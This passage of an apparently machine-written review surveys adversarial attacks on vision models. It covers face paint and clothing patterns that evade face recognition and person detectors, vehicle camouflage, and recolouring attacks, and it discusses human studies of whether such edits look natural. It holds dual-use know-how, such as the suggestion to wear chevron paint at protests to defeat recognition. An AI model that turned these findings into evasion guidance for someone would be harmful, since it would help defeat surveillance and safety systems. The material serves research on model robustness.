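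All three transformers in the study still recognised more than 90% of faces painted with the best chevrons, while the seven convolutional networks averaged 75%. Borsukiewicz and colleagues did not test why. Transformers can relate distant parts of a face to each other from the first layer, so they may depend less on any one painted area. Training data also seems to matter. Four of the models, three convolutional networks and one transformer, were trained on the same set of real faces, Glint360K. On real wearers, the three convolutional networks scored 97%, 80% and 95%, and the transformer scored 91%, about their average. The models that did badly were trained on smaller collections or on computer-generated faces. In the GPT-5.2 simulation, though, the transformer scored 50% and the three convolutional networks scored 12% to 31%. The transformer design may therefore help more against strong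 distortions than against the weaker effect of real paint.

Chevrons across a face are conspicuous in most places, but they would look normal at a football match, a protest or a military exercise. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest using them at protests and parades.

### What a natural look costs

Any rule about appearance excludes some patterns, so the strongest pattern that obeys the rule cannot be stronger than the strongest one overall. But a search rarely finds the strongest pattern, and a restriction can help by keeping the search from getting stuck on weak ones, as the smoothness term did for Liu and colleagues. The clearest way to measure how much a naturalness term weakens an attack is to run the same method with and without it.

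Wang, Liu and colleagues did this for DAS. The accuracy figures below are averages over the four classifiers in their simulator. Structural similarity compares the attacked picture with an unattacked one, and a score of 1 means the two are identical.

| Terms in the search | Classifier accuracy | Structural similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (unaltered car) | 65.1% | not applicable |
| Attack only | 36.3% | 0.69 |
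| Attack and naturalness | 39.5% | 0.76 |
| Naturalness only | 58.2% | 1.00 |

At the chosen weight, the naturalness term weakened the attack by about three percentage points of accuracy and modestly increased similarity. At higher weights, similarity rose to almost 1 and the attack lost its remaining effect. In the last row, which shows the sticker with no attack, accuracy fell on two classifiers, by 26 points in one case, and rose on the other two, by up to 9 points. An ordinary decoration can therefore change a model's accuracy by more than the naturalness term did.

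In the face study, Borsukiewicz and colleagues similarly ran their search once with any colours and once with a fixed palette, then tested the best patterns on four models using a simple digital overlay. Averaged over all pairings of design model and test model, restricting the palette raised recognition from 47% to 69% for chevrons and from 58% to 72% for stripes, making the patterns less effective. Even so, one restricted pattern beat two of the three unrestricted ones in the GPT-5.2 test, apparently because the searches for those two had got stuck.

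Hu, Chu and colleagues found the same trade-off in AdvCaT, where giving the search more control over the random numbers that pick each colour raised the success rate but made the pattern look less like camouflage.

AdvTiles is the best evidence that a pattern can look natural without losing much attack strength. In the YOLOv5 comparison it scored 97.5%, about the same as the two strongest garish patterns when they were repeated over the whole outfit (96.9% and 97.2%). When those patterns covered only part of the clothes, they scored 39.1% and 72.5%, so covering the whole body seems to matter more than how strange the pattern looks. But the comparison is between different methods, not the same method with and without a naturalness term, and Wang, Long and colleagues judged how natural the patterns look from pictures rather than people's ratings.

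Other papers show how a naturalness term changes the pattern's appearance, but not how it changes the attack's success. Yan and colleagues found that their naturalness term raised colour similarity with the surroundings from 64.2% to 75.3%, but gave no success rate without it. Fang and colleagues showed that vehicles take on similar, unnatural colours without the style loss, but did not report how much stronger the attack became.

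## Why do colour and texture changes that people see through mislead models?

Most of the attacks described so far leave an object's shape alone, and people recognise objects mainly by shape. Models evidently use other information too. They may tie colours to particular classes, or rely on texture more than people do. Their training data may also contain too few unusual colours, in which case some of these "attacks" are ordinary mistakes. These explanations overlap. If nearly every golf cart in the training photos stands on grass, a model can learn to link green with golf carts, and the photos also show few, if any, on sand.

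### Colours that go with a class

Results from a less restricted version of cAdv suggest that models may link colours to classes. When Bhattad and colleagues let the attack change the colorization network itself, without any colour hints, the colours often matched the target class. With "golf cart" as the target, a green tint spread over the whole picture, and photos of golf carts usually contain a lot of grass. With "tench", a kind of fish, as the target, the grey road around a car turned blue. The classifier labelled the picture "tench" although the car was still clearly visible. Bhattad and colleagues suggest that the blue made the picture resemble a fish in the sea.

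These are a few chosen examples, and the search may have hidden other misleading patterns in the colours. A more direct test removes everything except colour. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) reduced each CIFAR photo to its average colour. Adversarially trained networks still beat random guessing on these plain squares, and did better than ordinary networks. Average colour therefore carries some information about the class, and some networks use it.

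In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of information at a time from 800 photos of everyday objects. They removed colour by converting the photos to greyscale, and texture by smoothing fine detail while keeping strong edges. They disrupted shape by cutting each photo into a grid of squares and shuffling them. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and models kept.

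| | No colour | Smoothed texture | Shuffled 3 × 3 | Shuffled 6 × 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 99.9% | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 92.4% | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.8% | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 97.7% | 92.1% | 93.0% | 63.6% |
| CLIP's vision transformer | 98.4% | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% |

Even the ResNet-50 with basic training lost less than a tenth of its accuracy on photos without colour. Burgert and colleagues mostly picked photos that a ResNet-50 labelled with high confidence, so accuracy might drop more on harder photos. Still, a classifier that depended heavily on colour would have lost much more.

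But a model can do well without colour and still be open to a recolouring attack, because a misleading colour can add evidence for the wrong class. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence, and the shape and texture in a photo give "car" 6 points and "tench" 1, so it labels the greyscale photo "car". If an attacker finds a blue that adds 7 points to "tench", the label changes to "tench".

Colour matters more in some other fields, such as medicine. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on medical images, converting them to greyscale cut accuracy substantially on most datasets. Doctors also use colour to judge skin lesions and stained tissue. Recolouring such an image might change the correct diagnosis, in which case the result would not be an adversarial example.

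### Texture against shape

The idea that models lean on texture comes mostly from an experiment in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). They used style transfer to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. A ResNet-50 labelled that picture "Indian elephant" with 64% probability. Geirhos and colleagues showed 1,280 such pictures to people and to four networks, and counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. Of these answers, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, while 77.9% of ResNet-50's matched the texture. After training on photos restyled as paintings, the same kind of network matched the shape 81% of the time, so its design did not force it to rely on texture.

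Later researchers found several problems with this "cue-conflict" test. Burgert and colleagues point out that the borrowed textures also contained colours and pieces of outline, and that style transfer spread them over the background as well as the object. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the texture from the background raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on restyled photos did.

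Many of the pictures are also hard to read. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures. People scored only 0.29 for the textures in the 2018 pictures, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The usual score also doesn't measure how well a model does overall, so a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

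Kim and colleagues built a test from clearer pictures that isolate either a shape or a texture. They measure a model's sensitivity to each by how high the correct label comes in its full list of answers:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{r_i}$$

N is the number of pictures and r_i is the position of the correct label for picture i. A label in first place scores 1 and one in tenth place scores 1/10. The texture preference is the sensitivity to texture divided by the sum of the sensitivities to shape and texture, so a model with 0.6 for shape and 0.4 for texture has a preference of 0.4. ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, almost exactly balanced between shape and texture, compared with 0.77 on the 2018 pictures.

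The shuffling results in the table suggest a different weakness. Smoothing the texture left the basic ResNet-50 with 80% of its accuracy, but shuffling small squares left it with 28%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, that is, small parts of an object such as a wheel or an ear. This dependence may also help explain why attacks that borrow a texture work, since style transfer also copies small arrangements of lines and colours.

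Newer models depend less on such details. With modern training, ResNet-50 did about as well on the shuffled photos as the vision transformer, so training seems to matter at least as much as design. CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text, came closest to people. Kim and colleagues found that the large OpenCLIP and DINOv2 vision transformers they tested all relied more on shape than on texture. DINOv2 learned from pictures alone, so a model can come to rely on shape without training on text.

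The evidence is mixed. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard image networks still mostly chose texture over shape on a small set of pictures where the two conflicted, while networks trained with guidance from language moved towards shape. Some of the objections to the 2018 pictures may apply here too, because this test also puts one object's texture on another's shape.

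The 2018 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues remains relevant to restyling attacks, even if it is a poor guide to how models process ordinary photos. An attacker adds a texture that conflicts with the shape, rather than removing the texture. The experiment showed that this can mislead a network without any search for a weakness. Many of the pictures were also hard for people, so not all of them would count as adversarial examples.

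### Vision-language models and odd colours

Models that take both pictures and text can often recognise an object in an unusual colour. *Benchmarking Attribute Discrimination in Infant-Scale Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests models on computer-generated objects, some in colours they rarely have in real life, and reports that the models still recognised them with high accuracy.

In *ColorBench*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 32 vision-language models on 493 photos with questions whose answers did not depend on colour. They made nine recoloured versions of each photo by shifting the hue by 90°, 180° or 270° in the whole picture, in the object the question was about, or in the largest unrelated region. A model got credit only if it answered correctly for the original and all nine versions.

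InternVL2.5-78B, the best model, managed this for 86.2% of photos, Gemini 2 Flash for 70.7% and GPT-4o for only 46.2%. When Liang and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step, its score rose to 69.9%. Larger models generally did better. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how the newest ones would perform.

GPT-4o's score may make it look worse than it is. The model made at least one mistake on 53.8% of photos, each shown in ten versions. If it got only one version of each of those photos wrong, it answered correctly for 94.6% of all the pictures. If it got all ten wrong, it answered correctly for 46.2%, and its mistakes had nothing to do with colour.

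Liang and colleagues also found that colour made models do worse on some tasks. Most models were better at finding camouflaged objects after the colour was removed from the photos.

### Colours that are missing from the training data

A model may also fail because its training data contained nothing like the recoloured photo. *Impact of Light and Shadow on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) credits Dosovitskiy and Brox with first showing that classifiers do worse when an object's colour differs from the training data.

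If this is the cause, more varied training colours should help. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a test on photos of house numbers, which come in many colours, where inverting the colours hurt performance less than changing the brightness or contrast. That fits this explanation, but it also fits the idea that models tie colours to classes, since a 7 can be any colour and so colour doesn't help a network recognise the digit. Training on recoloured photos raised VGG16's accuracy under the hue-and-saturation shift from 5.7% to 69.1%.

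Bhattad and colleagues suggest a more specific gap in the training data. At most edges in a photo, such as the outline of a red apple against dark leaves, both colour and brightness change. At an isoluminant edge, only the colour changes, so the edge disappears in greyscale. cAdv creates isoluminant edges by keeping a photo's lightness and painting blobs of new colour over it. The researchers think it likely that ImageNet classifiers have never seen isoluminant colours and that cAdv might exploit this, but they did not test the hypothesis.

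In real scenes, colour can change at an edge without a change in brightness. Hansen and Gegenfurtner (2009), in *Independence of color and luminance edges in natural scenes*, analysed more than 700 photos from a camera calibrated to match human colour vision. Most edges had both kinds of change, but edges with only a colour change were no rarer than edges with only a brightness change. The strength of the brightness change at an edge also barely predicted the strength of the colour change. The two shared less than 0.1 bits of information, out of a possible 10.

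Other researchers disagree. *How redundant are luminance and chrominance information in natural scenes?* describes the literature as contradictory and cites a 2008 study by Zhou and Mel in which brightness defined most edges and colour added little. Hansen and Gegenfurtner object that the study used uncalibrated JPEG photos. But ImageNet also consists of such photos, so the 2008 result may better describe a classifier's training images.

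Even if isoluminant edges are rare in ImageNet, that can explain only some of the attacks. ColorFool shifts every pixel in a region by the same amount, so it adds no edges inside the region. The hue-and-saturation shift changes the whole photo and mostly recolours existing edges.

### One random recolouring, or the worst of a thousand?

ColorFool and the hue-and-saturation shift try random colours until the model makes a mistake. Their success rates therefore reflect both distribution shift, the ordinary loss of accuracy on pictures that differ from the training data, and the attacker's freedom to keep trying and use only the result that is worst for the model.

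The second effect can be large. If each random recolouring has a chance p of changing the model's answer, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each recolouring has a 14% chance (p) of fooling the model, at least one of ten tries will succeed 78% of the time, and at least one of twenty will succeed 95% of the time. A model that copes with most odd colours can therefore still fail on nearly every photo when an attacker tries many recolourings. Real photos differ, and some may resist every recolouring while others fool the model on the first try, so only an experiment can show how much searching raises the attack's success rate.

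A clean experiment would recolour each photo many times, always drawing from the same range of colours. It would compare the average error rate for a single recolouring with the share of photos the model gets wrong at least once. It would also measure the error rate on the original photos and check that people still recognise the objects after recolouring.

Hosseini and Poovendran tested both random recolouring and a search for recolourings that fool the model, using VGG16 on CIFAR-10. One random change of hue fooled the network on just over 14% of photos, while the full search raised its error rate from 6.4% to 94.3%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because later tries in the search also change the saturation. *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) used the same kind of shift as random noise, with smaller changes in saturation, but did not search for the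 worst case.

Transfer tests by Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues give a rough estimate of how often random recolouring changes an ImageNet model's answer. When they altered the hue and saturation of photos to mislead AlexNet, the new colours also changed ResNet-50's answer for 35.9% of photos. The search ignored ResNet-50 and stopped as soon as AlexNet's answer changed, so for ResNet-50 these recolourings were fairly close to random. The estimate is probably too high, since colours that mislead one network are more likely to mislead another. It also includes harmless changes of answer, such as from one breed of dog to a similar one. For ColorFool, whose colours are usually milder, the figure was 11.4%.

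When Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues ran ColorFool repeatedly, the photos on which the attack always succeeded typically took only a few trials. The colour shifts in early trials are very small, so the classifier must have been close to changing its prediction on these photos from the start.

Targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen wrong label, are much harder to explain as ordinary mistakes. On ImageNet, cAdv nearly always produced the chosen label, while random hue-and-saturation shifts almost never did.

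Researchers testing adversarial clothing often also photograph people in random camouflage, which helps separate the effect of the designed pattern from that of any busy print. In the physical test of AdvCaT, random camouflage never hid anyone from Faster R-CNN, so the designed pattern's effect was almost entirely adversarial. In the AdvTiles simulation at 9 metres, however, an ordinary busy print could account for about half of the failures.

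## Do people notice that a photo has been recoloured or restyled?

Recolouring and restyling attacks rest on the assumption that people will take the altered photo for an ordinary one. Researchers have tested this far less often than whether the attacks fool models. *How Real Is Real?* (2024), which introduced a prototype of the SCOOTER study, noted that few papers on unrestricted attacks had used human raters, and that none of these offered statistically significant results. When Fazlija and colleagues reviewed the literature again for the full study, they found that some papers, including the one that introduced the hue-and-saturation shift, never assessed how the altered photos looked, and that many others relied on automatic scores.

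### AdvCam: "natural and realistic"?

Duan and colleagues recruited 130 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants saw one picture at a time and said whether it was "natural and realistic". The pictures were the 355 successful attacks from the targeted test, made with AdvCam, a norm-bounded attack or an ordinary adversarial patch. Participants gave 1,953 answers, about 15 per person and five or six per picture.

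Participants judged AdvCam's pictures natural 80.7% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the norm-bounded attack and 19.0% for the patches. The lead over the patches is far too large to be chance, but the 3.4-point lead over the norm-bounded attack may well be. The paper gives a margin of about 1.5 percentage points for each of the two higher figures. If these margins are standard errors, the gap is only about one and a half times its own standard error. Duan and colleagues conclude only that AdvCam is as stealthy as the norm-bounded attack, which would still be notable for an attack with no limit on pixel changes.

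Duan and colleagues report no ratings for untouched photos, so it is hard to tell how good AdvCam's 80.7% is. People do find fault with real photos. In a small test in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), participants judged 8.5% of unaltered photos to be modified. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), 7.4% of the ratings for original images were 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, where both scores mean conspicuous changes. AdvCam fell short by about 11 points if untouched photos would have scored about 92% with Duan's participants, but by almost nothing if they would have scored 81%.

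The disguises in this test were also fairly easy, because the style image always came from the same class as the photo. A mailbox, for example, took on the look of another mailbox. The ratings therefore don't cover disguises such as rust, snow or stains on a sign.

### cAdv and tAdv: which of the two is real?

Bhattad and colleagues ran a larger study on the same website, with 598 workers. Workers saw an altered and an unaltered photo together for three seconds, then chose the realistic one. Each attack had 600 pairs, and at least ten workers judged each pair. If workers cannot tell the photos apart, they will choose the altered one half the time.

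The table shows how often they did so. The middle column gives the largest change to any colour value in a photo, averaged across photos, as a share of the full range. For cAdv, a higher k means more of the original colours are kept.

| Attack | Largest change | Altered photo chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Norm-bounded, usual strength | 5% | 49.7% |
| Norm-bounded, stronger | 21% | 35.5% |
| Norm-bounded, strongest | 35% | 33.2% |
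| cAdv, k = 8 | 43% | 47.6% |
| cAdv, k = 4 | 45% | 47.3% |
| cAdv, k = 2 | 49% | 43.7% |
| tAdv, least texture | 20% | 43.3% |
| tAdv, most texture | 32% | 40.6% |

To interpret these percentages, suppose workers recognise the altered photo with certainty in a share d of the pairs and guess in the rest. They would then choose it in (1 − d)/2 of all pairs. A score of 47.6% gives a d of about 5%, and 43.3% gives about 13%. For the strongest norm-bounded attack, d is about 34%. This suggests that people mind a large, smooth colour change much less than an equally large amount of pixel noise.

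A score close to 50% could also arise because workers prefer some subjects to others, as Bhattad and colleagues found. Workers chose cAdv's altered photos 65% of the time when the subject was a merganser, a kind of duck, and 30% of the time when it was a photocopier. The ordinary norm-bounded attack, whose changes are hard to see, produced a wider split of 75% and 27%.

This would be strange if each pair had shown the same photo before and after the attack, since both versions would show the same object. The pairs probably combined different photos, which also fits the use of 600 pairs for 200 altered photos. If a worker finds photos of ducks more convincing than photos of photocopiers, regardless of which one was altered, their answers push the average towards 50%.

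A worker who clicks at random also chooses the altered photo half the time. If a third of the workers did this and the others chose the altered photo 40% of the time, the average would be 43.3%. Bhattad and colleagues discarded anyone who finished in less than 30 seconds, but they describe no attention checks. The ranking of the attacks is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that people could barely tell cAdv's photos from real ones.

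### ColorFool: an automatic score

Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues scored ColorFool's images with NIMA (neural image assessment) and used no human raters. NIMA is a network that predicts how highly people would rate a photo's quality, and it was trained on photos collected for aesthetics research. The next table gives average scores for images built to fool ResNet-50, on the private scenes and on ImageNet.

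| Images | Private scenes | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 5.02 | 5.23 |
| Norm-bounded, many small steps | 4.88 | 4.88 |
| Hue-and-saturation shift | 5.05 | 4.80 |
| ColorFool without region rules | 5.24 | 5.24 |
| ColorFool | 5.22 | 5.24 |

ColorFool's images scored as well as the originals or slightly better. So did images from the version without region rules, which can turn skin and sky any colour and which Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues describe as producing unrealistic colours. Although the norm-bounded images differ least from the originals, they scored lower than images from either version. NIMA evidently measures something closer to appeal than to realism, and a plainly edited photo can still be attractive. The score differences are also tiny compared with the standard deviation, which the paper reports as about 4.4.

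### How the SCOOTER study worked

Fazlija and colleagues designed their study to avoid most of these weaknesses. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid online research, and took them through four stages:

1. Participants had to report that they spoke fluent English and were not colour-blind.
2. They then took a colour-vision test with five pictures of the kind opticians use, in which a digit may be hidden among coloured dots. One mistake ended the study for them.
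3. They read a short explanation of what counts as a modified photo, and had to find the modified photo in at least five of six pairs. The researchers had made these examples by hand in an online photo editor, so that nobody learned the marks of a particular attack.
4. They rated 106 pictures one at a time. Fifty were unaltered, 50 came from a single attack, and six were attention checks. Three of the checks were badly distorted photos, and three contained a written instruction to choose a certain answer. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two or more.

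Of the 128 people invited to rate the hue-and-saturation shift, 17 failed the colour test, 16 failed the pairs test, 5 failed the attention checks, and 16 left or had technical problems. Some of those who failed the colour test may have been careless, since many never chose "I don't see a digit". The remaining 74 rated the attack. Another 61 people rated cAdv, 61 rated Natural Color Fool, and separate groups of 50 rated DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, for a total of 346 raters.

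Raters used the five-point scale from −2 (modified) to +2 (real), with 0 for "unsure". Each rater saw a random selection of photos, which did not necessarily include both versions of the same photo. Raters therefore judged altered photos without the originals beside them.

The victim model was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against changes of up to 4 in pixel values that range from 0 to 255, so an attack on it has to do more than add faint noise. Fazlija and colleagues chose 2,966 test photos that the model labelled correctly with high confidence and that each showed only one kind of ImageNet object. They excluded photos with watermarks, coloured borders or visible filters because raters might have mistaken these for attacks.

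### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

To support the claim that altered photos pass as real, a study has to show that altered and unaltered photos get about the same average rating. An ordinary significance test cannot show this, because it only measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference. Unsurprising data could mean that there is no difference or that the study had too few raters to detect one.

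Suppose a small study finds that people rate real photos 0.5 points higher than altered ones, with a standard error of 0.4. The gap is not statistically significant, because it is only 1.25 standard errors and the usual threshold is about two. But the data are compatible with any gap from about −0.3 to 1.3, and a gap of 1.3 would mean the attack was easy to spot.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the gap is larger than some tolerance, and the researcher has to rule this out in both directions. With a tolerance of 0.2 and a large sample, the two conditions are roughly:

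$$\frac{d + 0.2}{s} > 1.645 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.2 - d}{s} > 1.645$$

Here d is the average rating of real photos minus that of altered ones, and s is the standard error of d. The threshold of 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk of error in each test. The small study's results are 1.75 and −0.75, so it fails the second condition and has not shown equivalence. A larger study with a gap of 0.1 and a standard error of 0.05 would show equivalence, because its results, 6 and 2, are both above 1.645. That gap would still be significant in an ordinary test, because it is two standard errors from zero, although it is too small to matter.

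Fazlija and colleagues estimated d and s with a statistical model that accounts for each rater having seen a different selection of pictures. To set the tolerance, they drew 50 million random groups of 50 raters from each of the first three experiments. In the hue-and-saturation experiment, the group averages for unaltered photos ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, at most 0.19 from the overall average of 0.92. A change of raters alone could therefore produce a gap of at most about 0.2. A larger tolerance might be defensible, but only a much larger one would have changed the results.

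### What the raters saw

All six attacks failed the test. The success rate in the table is the share of the 2,966 photos on which the attack fooled the victim model. Raters saw only successful attacks. The gaps use unrounded averages.

| Attack | Success rate | Unaltered photos | Altered photos | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |
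| Hue-and-saturation shift | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |

The smallest gap is more than five times the tolerance of 0.2, and the largest is almost 14 times. Failing an equivalence test doesn't by itself prove that two things differ, but the p-value for the upper limit was 1.000 to three decimal places for every attack. A p-value that high means the data fit a gap far above 0.2 and are almost impossible to reconcile with one below it.

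On average, raters placed the photos from cAdv and Natural Color Fool between "probably modified" and "definitely modified". Natural Color Fool often spread strong colours over the whole picture, while cAdv left distinct patches. DiffAttack made some textures unrealistically smooth and garbled written text. AdvPP sharpened edges slightly and deformed things in the background. ACA tended to draw the main object in an abstract way, with little detail behind it.

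AdvPP and ACA also made raters less sure about the real photos. Raters in those groups spent more than eight seconds on each picture, compared with six to seven in the others, and gave the unaltered photos lower ratings. Raters seem to recognise untouched photos more easily when the edits are obvious, and to doubt all the photos when the edits are subtle. The gap between the ratings of real and altered photos is therefore worth comparing, as well as the ratings of the altered photos. For example, photos altered by the hue-and-saturation shift have a higher average rating than those altered by ACA, but the gap is also slightly larger.

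The hue-and-saturation shift did surprisingly well for the oldest and simplest method. Bhattad and colleagues had called its images unrealistic and presented cAdv as the more natural alternative, but these raters found cAdv's images more obvious. The comparison isn't quite fair to cAdv, because the shift fooled the model on only one photo in seven, and a mild change may have been enough for those photos. It also isn't quite fair to Natural Color Fool, which fooled the model on nearly all the photos, so the random sample that raters saw probably included many that were hard to attack.

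The participants were not representative of the public, since their median age was 29 and South Africans were overrepresented. The researchers also could not control the participants' screens. Fazlija and colleagues compared raters by age, sex and time of day and found no group whose ratings contradicted the main result. Including seven extra cAdv raters who had found only four of the six modified photos in the pairs test barely changed that attack's averages.

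### Why earlier studies gave better results

Workers in Bhattad and colleagues' study chose cAdv's photos almost as often as real ones, yet the same attack produced one of the largest gaps in Fazlija and colleagues' newer study. Bhattad and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50, which can be fooled with smaller changes than the adversarially trained model in the newer study. Fazlija and colleagues noticed that the colours in their cAdv and Natural Color Fool images were stronger than in the examples printed in the original papers. They suggest that the robust model required larger changes, or that the original researchers picked flattering examples. Fazlija and colleagues also used photos that the model labelled with high confidence, which probably required larger changes too.

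The raters also had a different task from Duan's participants, who only had to say whether a picture was natural and realistic, and an edited photo can be both. The raters had signed up for a study called "How good are you at detecting modified images?" and could earn a place on a leaderboard with correct answers. They were instructed to treat unusual colouring as a sign of editing. Someone who scrolls past a photo of a blue wall and hasn't been told to look for edits is less likely to think about editing.

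However, people who are warned about edits do not suspect every picture. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants looked for pictures altered by a norm-bounded attack among 25 altered and 25 clean ones. They identified 42% of the altered pictures when the norm limit was 16, and 27.4% when it was 8. Raters in the SCOOTER study also knew they were looking for edits, and still rated most untouched photos as probably real. The instructions may have lowered the ratings of oddly coloured photos, but they are unlikely to explain rating gaps of two points or more.

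The studies also differed in viewing time. Bhattad's workers had three seconds for two photos, while the newer raters spent an average of 6.8 seconds on one and could go back to it. Longer viewing may help people find a deformed background or a patch of misplaced colour. In the newer study, however, faster participants tended to do better, so slow, careful inspection was not essential.

Results for DiffAttack can vary a lot from one study to another. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, eight participants saw single pictures and judged each one "original" or "modified". They called 57.0% of DiffAttack's pictures original, compared with between 11.5% and 19.2% for three other attacks and 91.5% for unaltered photos. DiffAttack therefore fell 34.5 points short of real photos. Its score is above the 50% that the paper gives as the chance level, but when people judge single pictures, the right comparison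 is the score for real photos, because 50% can simply mean that people caught half the fakes. *Latent Transfer Attack* treats the study as only a rough indication because it was so small.

Raters in the study for *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* also found DiffAttack's images lower in quality than those of the paper's own method. They compared two images, looking for differences such as colour, which makes flaws easier to find. Their ratings are therefore weak evidence of whether people would notice a problem in an image seen on its own.

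None of these studies ran the same attack against an ordinary model and a robust one, then had the same raters judge both sets of images under the same instructions. That would be the clearest way to separate these causes.

### Checks on other models

Fazlija and colleagues tested their images on four more classifiers, an ordinary ResNet-50 and three vision transformers, none of them adversarially trained. For each image, they compared the number of these models it fooled with its average human rating. The correlations were close to zero, from −0.16 for DiffAttack to 0.08 for cAdv, so images that fooled more models were not clearly easier or harder for people to spot.

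They conclude from this that their findings do not depend on the victim model, but the check supports a narrower point, because all the images had been built to defeat the robust ResNet-50 and their colours were as strong as that model required. An attacker who only needs to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 might succeed with milder changes, and testing the strong versions on more models does not show how those milder changes would look.

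A seventh study tested GA-DMI-FSA, a quite different attack from 2023. It builds an altered photo using a group of models, without any access to the victim model, and uses a second group to find the smallest change that should be enough to fool it. Only 108 of the 2,966 images fooled the robust ResNet-50, a success rate of 3.6%. Another 50 people rated these images at −0.52 on average and the real photos at 0.49. The gap of 1.01 is slightly smaller than AdvPP's but still about five times the tolerance.

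Nobody in these experiments rated images from ColorFool or AdvCam. ColorFool might do better than Natural Color Fool because it leaves people's colours unchanged and keeps plants, water and sky within their usual range of colours. AdvCam changes only one region of the photo, which could make the change harder to notice or make the region stand out. For both attacks, the evidence that people accept the images still comes from the original papers, and for ColorFool that evidence includes no human judgements.

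### Fooling the model and fooling people

Natural Color Fool was the most successful attack on the model and the least convincing to people, while AdvPP was the least successful and the most convincing. Across the six attacks, the two rankings are nearly opposite, although Fazlija and colleagues say that the two kinds of success do not correlate. The rank correlation between the success rate and the rating of the altered photos is about −0.83, on a scale from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the exact reverse). Six attacks are too few to establish a rule, and each used only one group of settings. But the pattern makes sense for a robust model, because large changes are more likely to fool it and people are more likely to see them.

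A high success rate is therefore no evidence that an attack looks natural, so researchers need to measure naturalness another way. Human ratings are expensive, at about £215 in participant payments for one study of this kind, which helps to explain why so many papers use automatic scores. Fazlija and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as a cheap first check.

They compared the six attacks on eight automatic metrics, most of which use a network's internal responses to measure how closely a set of altered photos resembles a set of real ones. On each metric, the best attack got five points and the worst got none. Natural Color Fool, the attack that people found most obvious, came first with 31 of a possible 40 points. The hue-and-saturation shift and DiffAttack had 21 each, and cAdv had 19. AdvPP and ACA, the two attacks with the smallest gaps, came last with 17 and 11.

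Part of this may be an artefact of how many images each attack contributed. Several of these metrics compare whole sets of images, and some give a small set a worse score even if every image in it is good. Natural Color Fool contributed more than 2,700 images and AdvPP only about 240. On one of the metrics, the Fréchet distance (lower is better), Natural Color Fool scored 147 and AdvPP 1,865. The attacks with the lowest success rates had the worst Fréchet distances.

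A second comparison avoids this problem by looking at one image at a time. For each of 15 metrics that compare an altered photo with its original, Fazlija and colleagues checked whether images with better scores also had better human ratings. The most reliable metric was TOPIQ, a network trained to judge image quality. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.46 for the hue-and-saturation shift and 0.27 for DiffAttack, but no more than 0.14 for the other four attacks, and slightly negative for cAdv. Structural similarity, which Wang, Liu and colleagues used to judge their car camouflage, had a correlation of only 0.07 for the hue-and-saturation shift.

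Such metrics measure how much a photo differs from its original. The raters were asked a different question, and they did not have the original beside the photo. Recolouring a beige wall a believable blue makes a large difference to the metric, but the result may look fine. A small patch of green on a cheek hardly affects the total, yet anyone would notice it.

How well the new colours suit the picture's content matters more. *Semantic Color Naturalness Breaker* (2026) proposes a measure of this, with lower scores meaning more natural colours. It correlates only weakly with structural similarity and other standard metrics, so it measures something they don't. The paper applies it to the output of networks that colour black-and-white photos. When one method drained the colour from these pictures, the score fell from 1.41 to 1.07. A recolouring that mostly greys a photo, as the hue-and-saturation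 shift often does, could therefore be scored as natural and still look edited.

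## Do people find camouflaged objects suspicious?

Spotting the edits in a photo exposes the attack, but people can notice a camouflaged car and think only that it looks unusual. Because the pattern is visible, the attacker needs people to accept it as decoration, dirt or damage. Whether they do depends on the pattern, the object and the place. For example, rust looks normal on an old road sign but odd on a new one.

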